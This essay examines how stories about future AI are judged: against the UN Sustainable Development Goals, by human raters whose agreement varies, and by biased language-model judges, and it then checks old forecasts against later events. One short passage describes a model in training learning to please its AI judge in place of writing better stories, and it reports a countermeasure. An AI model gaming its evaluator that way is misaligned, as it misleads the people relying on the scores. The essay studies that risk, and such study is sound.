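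Few targets are close to being met. For its 2026 report, the United Nations had enough data to assess trends for 139 of the 169 targets. Of these, 15 percent were on track or already met, 21 percent showed moderate progress, 32 percent showed marginal progress, 17 percent had stagnated and 15 percent had fallen below their 2015 level. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN research network, projects that 16 percent of targets will be met by the deadline, according to WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). A story set in January 2031 in which the world has met all seventeen goals might get full marks for alignment, but it should score very low for realism.

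A good result on an indicator doesn't always mean much, either. [Re]Group's *Slaying the Dragon*, a newsletter from October 2026, examines the targets that the UN counts as successes. Target 17.6, on international cooperation in science and technology, was on track because fixed-broadband subscriptions had grown by an average of 5.9 percent a year. A story about laboratories in Nairobi and Lima sharing an AI would illustrate that target much better, but nothing in it would affect the indicator.

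### One boy on a tram

This invented scene would probably please a judge who was looking for Goal 4:

> Emil is nine and dyslexic, and he has spent two years pretending to read. On the tram across Zurich, his AI tutor shows him the same three lines about octopuses for the fourth time, with the long words broken up. His mother looks out of the window to avoid looking at him. He gets to the end. "They've got three hearts," he tells her, and she says she didn't know that.

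| What "aligned" means | How the scene does |
|---|---|
| **It touches a goal's theme** | Passes. It is about education, and about a child whom target 4.5 might cover. |
| **It shows a target being met** | Fails. Emil learns to read, but the reader finds out nothing about other children. |
| **It shows AI causing this** | Passes for Emil, more or less. He might have learned anyway with a patient teacher. |
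| **It counts harms to other goals** | Fails. The scene leaves out the tutor's electricity use and whether a reading specialist lost her job. |

Judges are most likely to be too generous on the second row. Suppose 600 of a country's 1,000 dyslexic pupils in one school year will finish upper secondary school, compared with 80 percent of all other pupils. The parity index is then 0.75. If Emil becomes the 601st to finish, it rises to 0.751.

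A tutor that helped every child in the country might not change the index. If the tutor raised completion from 60 to 72 percent among dyslexic pupils and from 80 to 96 percent among the rest, both groups would be much better off, but the index would still be 0.75. It would rise only if dyslexic pupils gained proportionally more than the others.

Emil's tutor could even make another index worse. According to the United Nations, the worldwide index comparing the poorest fifth of children with the richest fifth is 0.34 for completing upper secondary school. If tutors raised the richest group's completion rate by a tenth and did nothing for the poorest, the index would fall to 0.31. Something like this is plausible, since more than half of primary schools in the least developed countries have no electricity, and about three quarters have no computers or internet.

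Pupils like Emil might not appear in the statistics at all. The indicator covers disability only "as data become available", and many countries struggle to break their figures down by disability. A writer who wants to show target 4.5 being met therefore needs to add something from outside the scene. Emil's mother could read on her phone that dyslexic pupils now finish school as often as everyone else, or the story could move to a village where the tutor runs on a solar panel. Either would take only a sentence or two, though the news item would feel contrived and make the story worse.

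The scene still suggests what equal access might feel like to a nine-year-old, which a parity index can't do. It deserves credit for its theme on that basis, but it shouldn't be treated as evidence about the target.

### Counting the targets that AI could help

The best-known attempt to link AI to the goals is the 2020 study by Vinuesa and colleagues, the source of the claim that AI could help with 79 percent of the targets and hinder 35 percent. The researchers acted as the experts themselves, judging whether there was published evidence of AI helping or hindering each of the 169 targets. One or more of them searched the literature on each goal, another who had not taken part reviewed the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. They accepted published research, including laboratory work, as well as reports from bodies such as the UN and documented commercial products. They excluded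 media reports and educated guesses.

A single published study was enough to establish a link, although most targets had several. There was evidence that AI could help with 134 targets and hinder 59. Since there are only 169 targets, at least 24 must be in both groups. One is target 1.1, on extreme poverty. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it can also raise the qualifications that employers ask for, which shuts poorer people out of jobs.

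The percentages don't measure the size of any effect. A target counts as helped whether AI would solve the problem or improve matters slightly in one laboratory. The totals also depend on which studies the researchers found. In a 2019 draft, Vinuesa and colleagues counted 128 targets as helped and 58 as hindered.

They did test how much the quality of the evidence mattered. They graded each reference from A, for strong data and methods with results that could apply widely, to D, for theory or speculation. They then weighted each target by its strongest reference, counting an A as 1, a B as 0.75, a C as 0.5 and a D as 0.25. The weighting lowered the share of targets helped from 79 to 71 percent, and the share hindered from 35 to 23 percent.

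Published evidence may understate the harms of AI. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that AI researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, and that harms can take longer to detect. They found signs of possible damage to the environment, but no strong evidence of it for any environmental target. A judge who accepts only published evidence will therefore tend to favour optimistic stories.

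The study is also old for this subject, since it appeared nearly three years before ChatGPT. Some of the same researchers' ideas reappear in *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies* (2022), which covers three of the goals in more depth and looks past 2030. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a systematic review from February 2026, is a more useful comparison. It covers AI uses that people have adopted and sorts them by the goals they affect directly, with some uses counting towards more than one goal.

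| Goal | Share of adopted AI uses |
|---|---|
| Industry, innovation and infrastructure (9) | 44.4% |
| Health (3) | 27.2% |
| Cities (11) | 13.7% |
| Decent work (8) | 11.4% |
| Education (4) | 6.1% |
| Climate action (13) | 0.6% |
| Poverty (1), gender equality (5), water (6), clean energy (7), life on land (15) | 0% |

Vinuesa and colleagues had found evidence that AI could help with every target on poverty, water and clean energy. The two results are compatible, because many things that work in a laboratory never reach the public, and a count of direct effects leaves out indirect ones. The difference still matters when judging whether a story shows AI causing progress. AI already has many uses in treating patients, so a story in which it improves a patient's treatment relies much less on what AI might do later than a story in which it ends poverty.

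### When one goal gets in the way of another

Both counts consider each goal separately. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) calls this a common weakness of research on AI and the SDGs, because progress on one goal can affect the others.

In a 2016 comment in *Nature*, Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck proposed a seven-point scale for such effects. It runs from +3, "indivisible", to −3, "cancelling", Nilsson explained in an interview with SEI, the environmental research institute where he worked. At +3, neither of two objectives can be achieved without the other. At +2, one reinforces the other, according to Trellis. At 0, neither helps nor hinders the other. At −3, progress on one can wipe out progress on the other. STRIVE, a health research consortium, gives an example from the comment: educating girls in southern Africa would improve the health of mothers, reduce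 poverty, and support gender equality and economic growth.

A judge could use the scale on Emil's tutor. Better reading helps people find decent work later, which might score a +2. The tutor also needs electricity. In 2020, Vinuesa and colleagues cited an estimate that information technology could use up to 20 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, up from about 1 percent. The judge might give education by AI a −2 for its effect on climate action if the tutor's power came from coal, or a score close to zero if it came from Swiss hydropower. The scene leaves out the power source, so the judge would have to ask the writer or guess.

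Adding the scores would be a mistake because it can hide effects that a school board would want to know about. A tutor with a +2 and a −2 would total zero, the same as a tutor that affects nothing. The number of pairs also grows quickly. The five goals in Modarresi Tehrani's project form 10 pairs, all seventeen goals form 136, and the 169 targets form 14,196. Nobody will score that many for a two-page story, so a judge has to choose the few pairs that matter and explain the choice.

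### Letting a language model choose the goals

Software can label a text with the goals it touches, which may appeal to judges with many contest entries to read. In *Large Language Model-Based Knowledge Graph System Construction for Sustainable Development Goals*, a speculative design project, Lin and Liao (2025) gave Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro the transcripts of 1,127 TED talks from January 2020 to April 2024 and asked which SDGs were highly relevant to each. The model assigned 3,730 labels, about three per talk. It assigned reduced inequalities (Goal 10) to 521 talks and clean water (Goal 6) to only 12.

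The instructions told the model to aim for "diversity and accuracy" and set no limit on the number of labels, which probably led it to add more. The model also worked without the official text of the goals. Lin and Liao acknowledge that the labels therefore reflect the model's own tendencies or chance, and call for repeated experiments. A smaller pilot, with 269 talks from 2023, gave similar results. But it used the same model on talks from the same period, so it doesn't show whether another classifier or a human reader would agree.

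Missing labels are especially easy to misread. The model linked 147 talks to gender equality and 107 to clean energy, but none to both. If the two labels were independent, about 14 talks would have had both. Lin and Liao suggest that these goals have little to do with each other. But women's groups at the UN's sustainability forum argued that energy policies shut women out of the benefits of cleaner power, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026). The TED speakers may not have discussed this connection, or the model may have missed it.

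Lin and Liao next had the model write imaginary round-table meetings, with an SDG as the host and TED talks as the guests. The model turned each transcript into a network of linked concepts, and then used the networks to propose new goals. It came up with six:

- good health for everyone, whatever their income, race or gender (Goals 3 and 10)
- affordable technology that helps people out of poverty (Goals 1 and 9)
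- better protection for poor people against climate disasters (Goals 1 and 13)
- equal opportunities for women and marginalised groups (Goals 5 and 10)
- an international alliance to deal with water problems (Goals 6 and 17)
- economic growth that brings decent jobs to poor people (Goals 1 and 8)

Each new goal combines two existing ones, which isn't surprising, because the instructions were to look for relationships between goals. None of the new goals deals with AGI, although it had been one of the most connected concepts in the pilot discussion of decent work. The method is a cheap and quick way to start a conversation about what should follow the SDGs, but it is less suited to finding what the present goals leave out.

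### What the goals leave out

The SDGs' largest omission for stories about AGI is human control. None of the 169 targets covers keeping powerful AI under human direction. A judge using the goals could give nearly full marks to a story about a city where an AGI provides clean water, good schools and a job for everyone, even if no one can switch the AGI off.

The closest targets are 16.6, on effective institutions, and 16.7, on inclusive decision-making. A strict judge could use them to mark the city down, but only if the rubric includes Goal 16, which Modarresi Tehrani had dropped. Even if it were included, a city could hold regular votes that its AGI respects for now, and the targets wouldn't require the judge to consider what happens if the AGI stops respecting the votes.

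Goh and Vinuesa (2021), in *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, support an eighteenth goal on digital technologies. They want rules for concrete applications of AI more than for the technology in general, so their goal might not cover a single system that can do almost anything. UN members also addressed AI outside the SDGs in 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, which includes a framework for governing AI. A judge worried about control could score it as a separate criterion instead of stretching the goals to cover it.

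#### Do warnings lose marks?

Suppose the writer adds a second child, Rosa, to Emil's story. Her school laid off its reading specialist once families began buying AI tutors, and her parents can't afford one. Rosa's half of the story concerns equal access more directly than Emil's does, but it lowers the story's alignment score if alignment means showing a target being met.

The trouble comes from confusing the world in a story with the story's treatment of it. Rosa's story describes a world that is bad for target 4.5, but it gives a good account of how the target could fail. The UN's progress report is mostly about targets that countries are missing, and nobody would call it poorly aligned with the SDGs. Dana's gloomier day lost a full mark partly for dwelling on harms, which makes sense if the score was for her world but much less sense if it was for the story.

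A judge can avoid the penalty by giving credit for harms as well as benefits, which is close to the fourth meaning of alignment. But a writer could then raise the score by adding a disaster for every goal, so the judge would still have to check whether the harms follow from anything in the story.

#### Why use the goals at all?

The main argument for judging stories against the SDGs is that the writer didn't invent them. All 193 UN member states adopted them in 2015, as UN India's *‘Shared blueprint for peace’* (2026) notes, so a judge who asks about wages or clean water is not just applying a personal idea of a good society. Officials also know the goals. Brazil and Mozambique use them to guide their national budgets, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and in India even village councils work with local versions, according to Down To Earth's *Hamburg Sustainability Conference 2026*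 (2026). The goals also cover enough subjects that a judge can use them to notice when a writer has thought carefully about robots but left out food.

Political support for the SDGs has weakened, however. Most countries remain committed, but the United States now actively opposes the goals' whole approach to development, WAME reports. Agreement among governments also never proved that the list was complete. Vinuesa and colleagues call the SDGs a political compromise and recommend using them alongside other international agreements, including those on human rights. The SDGs are more useful to a judge as a list of subjects that a story shouldn't leave out than as a full definition of a good future.

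### After 2030

Many AGI stories take place after the goals expire in 2030. The Future of Life Institute's contest was set in 2045, and Joan's library in 2036. A story in which dyslexic pupils have equal access to education in 2045 could count as meeting target 4.5 or as missing it by fifteen years.

Mark Lawrence, a director of the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam, argues in the institute's *The Post-2030 Agenda* (2026) that the SDGs remain valid because they come from human rights, which have no end date. That argument works well for broad aims such as education for all, but less well for targets that include a date or an amount. Lawrence also thinks the list needs to change. He points out that a world that met every SDG still wouldn't be fully sustainable, and he finds it hard to imagine a serious successor to the goals that ignores the opportunities and risks of AI.

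Formal talks on that successor will start at the UN General Assembly in autumn 2027, and informal ones are under way in the European Union and at BRICS and G20 meetings, according to Koehler's *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030* (2026). SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that a new UN Secretary-General will take over at around the same time. Amina Mohammed, the deputy secretary-general, said in July 2026 that the UN was not trying to replace the 2030 agenda but was considering several options, including a new set of goals, according to El Balad's *الأمم المتحدة* (2026).

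The proposals so far differ mostly in how much of the SDG framework they would keep. Jeffrey Sachs, who heads the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, told Down To Earth that he wants the framework to continue with more attention to how countries carry it out. In *Beyond 2030*, Mbengue (2026) calls for more political realism and stronger accountability for human rights. In November 2026, several dozen experts from various countries met in Geneva and proposed extending the framework to 2050, according to ПРАЙМ's *Титов призвал видоизменить цели устойчивого развития после 2030 года* (2026). Boris Titov, the Russian president's envoy on the SDGs, said that each country should set its own priorities within the framework.

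Extending the goals to 2050 would bring a story set in 2045 back within the period they cover. But if countries chose their own priorities, the same story could earn different scores in different places. Judges in a country that put water first might give little weight to Emil's tutor, while those in a country that put schools first might ask why Rosa doesn't have one.

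## Would other judges give the same scores?

Modarresi Tehrani is the only named judge of Dana's two days, whose scores differ by half a mark on every criterion. A second judge could easily have reversed all three results. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent judges give the same work the same scores. Researchers estimate it by having several people score the same set of works without consulting each other, so it can't be estimated from one judge's scores.

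### Three judges and four stories

Suppose Ruth, Tomas and Wen judge a contest and score the stories of four characters from earlier sections for realism, out of four:

| Story | Ruth | Tomas | Wen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joan's library** | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 9 |
| **Marit's ferry** | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| **Emil's tutor** | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 7.5 |
| **Nadia's morning** | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |

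Joan and Marit tie, so half a mark from any judge would decide the prize. Either one would have won with a 3 from Wen.

The usual measure of reliability for scores like these is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the works and not the judges. The scores in the table vary for three reasons. Some stories are better than others, and some judges are stricter (Wen averages 2, Tomas almost 2.9). The rest is unexplained, such as Tomas's particular liking for the ferry. Statisticians estimate a variance for each source, which here gives 0.48 for the stories, 0.19 for strictness and 0.06 for the rest:

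intraclass correlation = 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.19 + 0.06) ≈ 0.66

A value of 1 would mean that all the variation came from the stories, and a value near 0 that hardly any did. If the contest only needs a ranking and every judge reads every story, Wen's strictness doesn't affect the result. The organisers could then leave out the 0.19, which raises the value to nearly 0.9. They could also average the three judges' scores, which is more reliable than using one judge's score.

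The measured agreement between judges also depends on which stories are in the contest. All three judges put Nadia's story last, which is partly why they look reliable. Without it, the intraclass correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.18, although the scores for the other three stories stay the same. The organisers could therefore report a respectable correlation even if the judges disagreed about which story should win.

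The same judges can appear to agree more or less depending on the measure used. *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?*, an Australian trial, reports three measures of agreement for pairs of raters who scored simulated emergencies. One pair agreed 83 percent of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56, and their intraclass correlation was 0.72. Even with sixteen emergencies to score, the margin of error on the correlation ran from 0.37 to 0.89, so four stories would reveal very little about how well judges agree.

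### How far readers agree about stories

Real readers can agree even less than Ruth, Tomas and Wen. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. They chose the better story in each pair on five criteria, including empathy and engagement, and then overall. On average, two readers made the same choice 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

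Scores averaged over five readers had an intraclass correlation of about 0.27. An earlier study with the same criteria reached 0.60, but its stories ranged from human writing to the output of weak AI models. In the new pairs, both stories came from strong models, so the readers had smaller differences to agree on. The same thing happened when Nadia left the contest. Judges who have narrowed a field to twenty finalists, as in the 2022 worldbuilding contest, probably face the same problem.

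The researchers think the students had different tastes and were not simply careless. Two of them seemed to base their overall choices mainly on engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to most of the criteria. The researchers also cite three pairs of stories on which all seven students agreed as evidence that the criteria still work when one story is clearly better. This is modest support, because seven people choosing by coin toss would also all agree on about one pair in 64.

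Experts agree with each other somewhat more. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which experts applied a set of creativity tests to fiction. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.41 overall and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 on individual tests.

Some foresight researchers now check whether judges agree before relying on their scores. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) turned criteria from the foresight literature into a method for judging crisis scenarios. They had scholars and practitioners try it to determine its inter-rater reliability, and planned to use it on data from a research project afterwards.

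Their main addition is creativity, which isn't among the five criteria that Dhami, Wicke and Önkal used for the Turkish scenarios. It fills a gap, because a scenario in which the next flood repeats the last one could be complete, coherent and plausible, and still leave a city unprepared for anything new. But judges may well disagree about creativity, so it particularly needs testing. Reliability also depends on the works as well as the judges, so a good result for crisis scenarios would not necessarily carry over to stories about Dana.

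### What goes wrong with rubrics

Without anchors, each judge has to decide what a 3 means, so judges who agree that realism matters can still disagree about what deserves full marks for it. Writing anchors is harder than choosing criteria, as medical educators found when they designed a form for judging the written scenarios they use in simulation training. According to *Development of a Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool (SSET)*, experts agreed moderately to almost perfectly on which six components to include, with kappas from 0.44 to 1, but the kappas for the scale and its anchors ranged from 0 to 0.49.

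When strict and lenient judges read different stories, the ranking can be unfair. If Wen alone had read Joan's story and Tomas alone had read Emil's, Emil would have beaten Joan by 3 to 2.5, even though none of the three judges scored Emil's story above Joan's. This can easily happen in a big contest, where no judge has time to read every entry.

Authors who score their own work have a different problem, which is that they know what they meant. The workshop participants in Coons's experiment may have filled gaps in the badly written scenarios from memory, and an author can fill every gap. Modarresi Tehrani knows how Mayor Byte came to run the city, or could make it up on the spot, but a reader has only the story. This evidence is indirect, and some authors are harsh on themselves, but nobody can tell from a score whether the author was harsh or lenient.

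#### Scores that run together

The halo effect is the tendency for a good impression on one criterion to raise the scores on others. A judge who enjoyed the joke about Dana's cat might then judge the city's waterfall more leniently.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found something similar with a language-model judge, which scores or compares texts in place of a person. The model had to mark 200 short stories, half written by people and half by AI, from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. When they asked for all eleven marks at once, the marks rose and fell together and didn't distinguish well-written but derivative stories from rough but original ones. They therefore asked for each mark separately, without showing the model the others.

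Marks on different criteria can also rise and fall together because the criteria overlap. Tutone and colleagues asked whether a story's core idea was fresh (novelty) and whether its approach avoided clichés (originality), which readers might treat as the same question. When 115 people scored the stories, their marks for creativity were linked to those on all ten other criteria. A halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would overlapping criteria, or stories that really were good or bad at everything.

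The criteria in the Dana rubric also overlap. According to its notes, a scenario earns credit for realism by exploring social and ethical questions, for narrative quality by raising relevant questions, and for SDG alignment by considering downsides such as data privacy. A thoughtful passage about surveillance could therefore earn marks under all three criteria. But a judge can tell at least some qualities apart, since most of the Turkish scenarios did better on coherence than on the other criteria.

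#### Adding up the marks

Scores on a rubric are usually ordinal, which means that they put works in order but don't say how far apart they are. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of how people and AI models judge creative writing, used a scale with clear anchors:

- **0**: fundamentally flawed or off-topic
- **1**: correct but formulaic
- **2**: competent but predictable
- **3**: creative enough to publish

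If one story gets a 3 and a 1 from two judges and another gets a 2 from both, their totals are equal. Treating the stories as equally good assumes that the step from formulaic (1) to predictable (2) is worth the same as the step from predictable to publishable (3). An editor might think the second step is worth three times as much. Publishable work would then count as 5, and the first story would lead by 6 to 4. The anchors don't rule out this weighting. The intraclass correlation also assumes equal steps, so a high value can't justify that assumption.

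Totals also hide disagreements about how much each criterion matters. The students who compared AI stories differed in how they weighted the criteria when making their overall choices, but a plain total counts every criterion equally. The choice of weights alone can change which of Dana's two days wins.

#### Writing for the judge

Once writers know the rubric, they can aim at it. A contestant who hears that SDG alignment counts for a third of the marks can put a goal number in every heading without making the story any better. (Such labels did not help the gloomier Dana story, though.)

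AI developers take this problem seriously because a model in training may try thousands of stories on the same judge. *POLARIS* (2026), a project that teaches small models to write long stories, used one AI judge to reward the model during training and different ones to evaluate it afterwards, so a model that had merely learned the first judge's preferences would be less likely to score well. This precaution doesn't measure how bad the problem is, but human contests could use it too.

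### What rubrics are good for

Despite these faults, a rubric with written reasons lets critics dispute specific points, which they couldn't do if the project had just declared the first story better. Modarresi Tehrani's note on realism mentions scented vents, so a reader can reply that vents are ordinary technology and ask about the anti-gravity zones.

Clearer anchors can also increase agreement. *Development of a Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool (SSET)* reports that after the medical educators revised their anchors, experts in a second round agreed significantly on every item but one. That round had only 22 complete responses, compared with 38 responses in the first, so some of the sceptics may have dropped out. The experts were also agreeing about the form itself, and two of them might still give the same scenario different scores.

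The evidence that training helps judges agree is mixed. The eleven annotators for *Beyond Correctness* trained for eight hours, which included practising on 50 examples and discussing the ones they disagreed about. Even so, the researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one. The seven students also had a training session and saw definitions of the criteria at the top of every page, but they agreed little more often than chance. Training can teach judges what "engagement" means, but it is unlikely to make them all give it equal weight, which matters most when two stories are close in quality.

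### Language models as judges

A language model could read in full and score all 144 entries to a contest like the 2022 one without fatigue, but people might not agree with its scores.

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, compared human and language-model judges of marketing ideas. They showed pairs of ideas by different AI models to 678 advertising and marketing practitioners, and collected 11,012 choices. The ideas were for 100 brands and were no longer than about fifty words, and the practitioners had no rubric. The researchers used the choices to rank sixteen models. Three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions.

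The researchers measured how well each judge's ranking matched the human one with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The results ran from 0.04 to 0.63:

| Judge | Lowest match | Highest match |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 0.04 | 0.34 |

Bhat and colleagues conclude that automated judges can't replace experts and are at most a coarse filter. But the human ranking was hard to match because many places in it depended on small differences. People would pick the best model's idea over the worst model's only about 61 percent of the time. The order also varied by country. Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, while Australians and Britons ranked it lower. The AI judges often put o3 near the top too, so a judge that disagrees with the average practitioner may still agree with some practitioners.

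#### Biases towards order, length and style

Bhat and colleagues had each judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a tie if the verdict changed. This precaution was sensible, since *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges on general answers in five languages and found that they favoured whichever answer came first, on every criterion and in every language. For overall quality, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders only 70 percent of the time.

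Bias towards length depends more on the model. In the same tests, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers considerably more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by padding some answers and cutting others short. Several judges, including Llama, preferred the padded versions, but Claude slightly preferred the originals. These answers were not stories, and a longer story may be better because it has room for a second character or a better ending. An organiser would have to test a particular model on stories before using it.

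Research on stories has found a larger problem, a strong preference among AI judges for certain kinds of AI writing. The study with seven student readers also tested a judge built from several language models and tuned to match human marks on older stories. In each of the 60 new pairs, one story was by a "reasoning" model, which AI developers train to work through a task before answering. The judge scored that story higher in 59 pairs, but the students chose it in 55 percent of their votes. In one group of 20 pairs, the students leaned towards the other model's stories, but the judge still chose the reasoning model's in 19.

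This comparison makes the judge look more extreme than its marks were. Its average gap between the two stories was only 0.41 points on a five-point scale, but a small, consistent lead produces a nearly unanimous result when every pair must have a winner. The consistency is still worrying, because the students' preferences were far less consistent. Style may explain part of the difference, since the judge gave higher marks to stories with shorter sentences. But sentence length can't explain all of it, because the sentences in the group of 20 pairs hardly differed in length.

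Tutone and colleagues' judge, Llama 3.3, was even more generous to AI. People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, too small a difference to mean much. Llama gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a perfect 5, so its scores can't show which AI story was best. On the human stories, its scores for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). But each story had only about two human ratings, and any judge would find it hard to match such noisy averages.

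The researchers call this self-preference, but the AI stories came from GPT-5.2, Claude and three other models, none of them a Llama. The judge preferred AI writing in general, or a polish that many AI models share. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) adds some evidence that judges don't simply prefer their own style. The later stages of training made small language models write more predictable fiction, but barely increased their preference for it as judges. Larger models might behave differently.

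The wording of the question also matters. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a language model's preferences among solutions to practical problems changed when researchers asked whether each was "unconventional" instead of "conventional". On creative writing, the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.159 with those of human reviewers.

#### Do newer models judge better?

Newer models do better on some tasks. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people marked 200 retold stories on four criteria. Gemini 3 Flash's marks had an average correlation of 0.44 with the middle of the three human marks. Each person's marks had an average correlation of 0.40 with those of the other two, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Two smaller models built for judging had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30. Gemini's correlation was highest for whether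 a story was complete (0.52) and lowest for whether it was logical (0.34), though logic is closer to what a realism score should measure.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports similarly close results. Its judge agreed with the human consensus 89.9 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6 percent of the time. On the quality criteria, however, the judge did slightly worse than people.

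Results are worse when two texts are equally correct and differ mainly in style, originality or feeling. Fourteen language models averaged 53.9 percent on the pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, where guessing would get 50, and models that reasoned first did no better. One small model trained specifically to compare texts and give reasons reached 82 percent in English. Two others of the same type got 57 and 63, so the method alone doesn't explain the 82 percent result.

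Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave a sample of the same pairs to several later models. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human verdicts 53 percent of the time, hardly better than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 51 percent. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, did better than both, at 64 percent. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57 percent but did not help several others. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement from 47 to 71 percent. Rubrics may help more with reports because a judge can check whether a report covers its subject, but has no similar test for whether a scene is moving.

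AI judges can also agree with each other and all be wrong. *SAGE* (2026) reports more than 94 percent agreement among AI evaluators of literature, after several rounds of checking their own work. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) points out that such agreement shows consistency but can't replace a comparison with human ratings. All five versions of the judge in the student study preferred reasoning models, so a vote among them would not have removed that preference.

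Language models are more trustworthy when they compare large groups of stories than when they judge individual ones. According to the survey of story research, their ratings match people's well for ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories. Errors on single stories can cancel out across hundreds, but a bias that affects all of them would not. Contests rank individual stories, as did the project that scored Dana's two days.

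The closest research to these day-in-the-life scenarios is *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), which compared several ways of having a language model write stories about medical AI. People preferred the researchers' own method 88 percent of the time with one model and 76 percent with another, and GPT-4o, as the judge, also ranked it first. The researchers didn't ask people to score the stories on separate criteria, because they thought it would be too tiring. The results therefore support using GPT-4o to choose a method for writing such stories, but not to decide whether a story deserves a 3 or a 3.5 for coherence.

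## Do the stories come true, and do they help their readers?

Judges can agree on a story's score without that score mattering to anyone else. A high score would mean more if high-scoring stories later proved accurate, or if they helped readers think better than low-scoring stories did. Accuracy can take decades to check, but some stories about technology are now old enough to compare with what happened.

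### The 2001 stories about 2010

In the European scenarios of 2001, Ducatel and colleagues surrounded Maria, Dimitrios, Carmen, Annette and Solomon with devices and services that they imagined for 2010. Eight of them show how mixed the outcome was:

| In the story | In 2010 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's rental car unlocks as she approaches and starts at the press of a button | On sale | Common |
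| Maria walks through immigration without stopping | Some airports had automatic gates, but travellers had to stop at them | A few airports have walk-through corridors |
| Dimitrios's digital double answers calls in his voice | No | AI can do this, but it is not how most people answer their families |
| Few people carry a mobile phone, because shared screens are everywhere | No, phones were still spreading | No, most adults carry one |
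| Dimitrios's son talks by video to a girl in Egypt, with live translation | Video calls were common, but live translation wasn't | Yes |
| Carmen collects her shopping from a box after the shop has closed | Parcel lockers existed in some places | Common in many countries |
| The city automatically slows cars when pollution rises | Some cities lowered speed limits on polluted days, but didn't control the engines | Much the same |
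| A room discusses Annette's homework with her and plans her day | No | A chatbot can do both, but few classrooms work this way |

Choosing a different eight would change the result. Someone who chose Maria's hotel video call, her heart monitor and the route guidance in her car would conclude that the stories predicted the future well.

The features that took longest to arrive mostly needed software that could hold a conversation. Ducatel and colleagues knew such software was pivotal but expected it to spread gradually, without a big breakthrough. They also thought Dimitrios's story was closer to reality than Carmen's, which needed new infrastructure and a public willing to share cars, and that Annette and Solomon's was probably the furthest off. But drivers had route guidance and strangers could arrange shared rides online well before anyone had a double like Dimitrios's.

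Burgelman, who had helped to compile the stories, looked back on them in *Slow Food, Slow Growth….Slow Ict. The Environmental Intelligence Perspective* shortly before their 2010 deadline. He admitted that the date would come too soon and that people still didn't live in surroundings that anticipated their needs, though he thought the technological vision was right. The two remaining bottlenecks were power for all the devices and software that could work out what people wanted.

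Burgelman criticised the social side more harshly. The group had imagined individuals receiving services, and missed how much people would make and share themselves on sites such as YouTube and Wikipedia. He also came to see Maria, the businesswoman who parents from a hotel room, as a product of an ideology of doing everything faster. His criticism is better evidence than his praise because he was assessing his own work.

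The stories also helped shape what they described. According to Burgelman, Philips quickly adopted the idea of ambient intelligence. José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010) note in *Ambient Intelligence* that the idea attracted considerable funding and led to many research groups and conferences. If a company builds a device because its managers liked it in a story, the story is accurate partly because they read it. Such influence would please the European Commission, which wanted to direct research, but it makes the accurate predictions weaker evidence of foresight.

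### A 2021 essay about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He started from the present and guessed the most plausible course of the next year, then the year after, and so on. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed with him how his predictions had turned out.

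Much of the technology developed roughly as he had described. He expected excitement about AI to build through 2023 and revenue that year to cover training costs. He thought developers would improve answers by having models write notes to themselves, then by organising several models into "bureaucracies" whose members check each other's work. Today's reasoning models and teams of agents work much like this. He also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

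Kokotajlo was less accurate about how people would respond. He expected a flood of AI propaganda to help split the internet, so that American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he adds that nobody outside the bot farms and platforms can measure the propaganda well. He also expected new chip factories to open faster than they did, and developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers mostly used coding, mathematics and web research.

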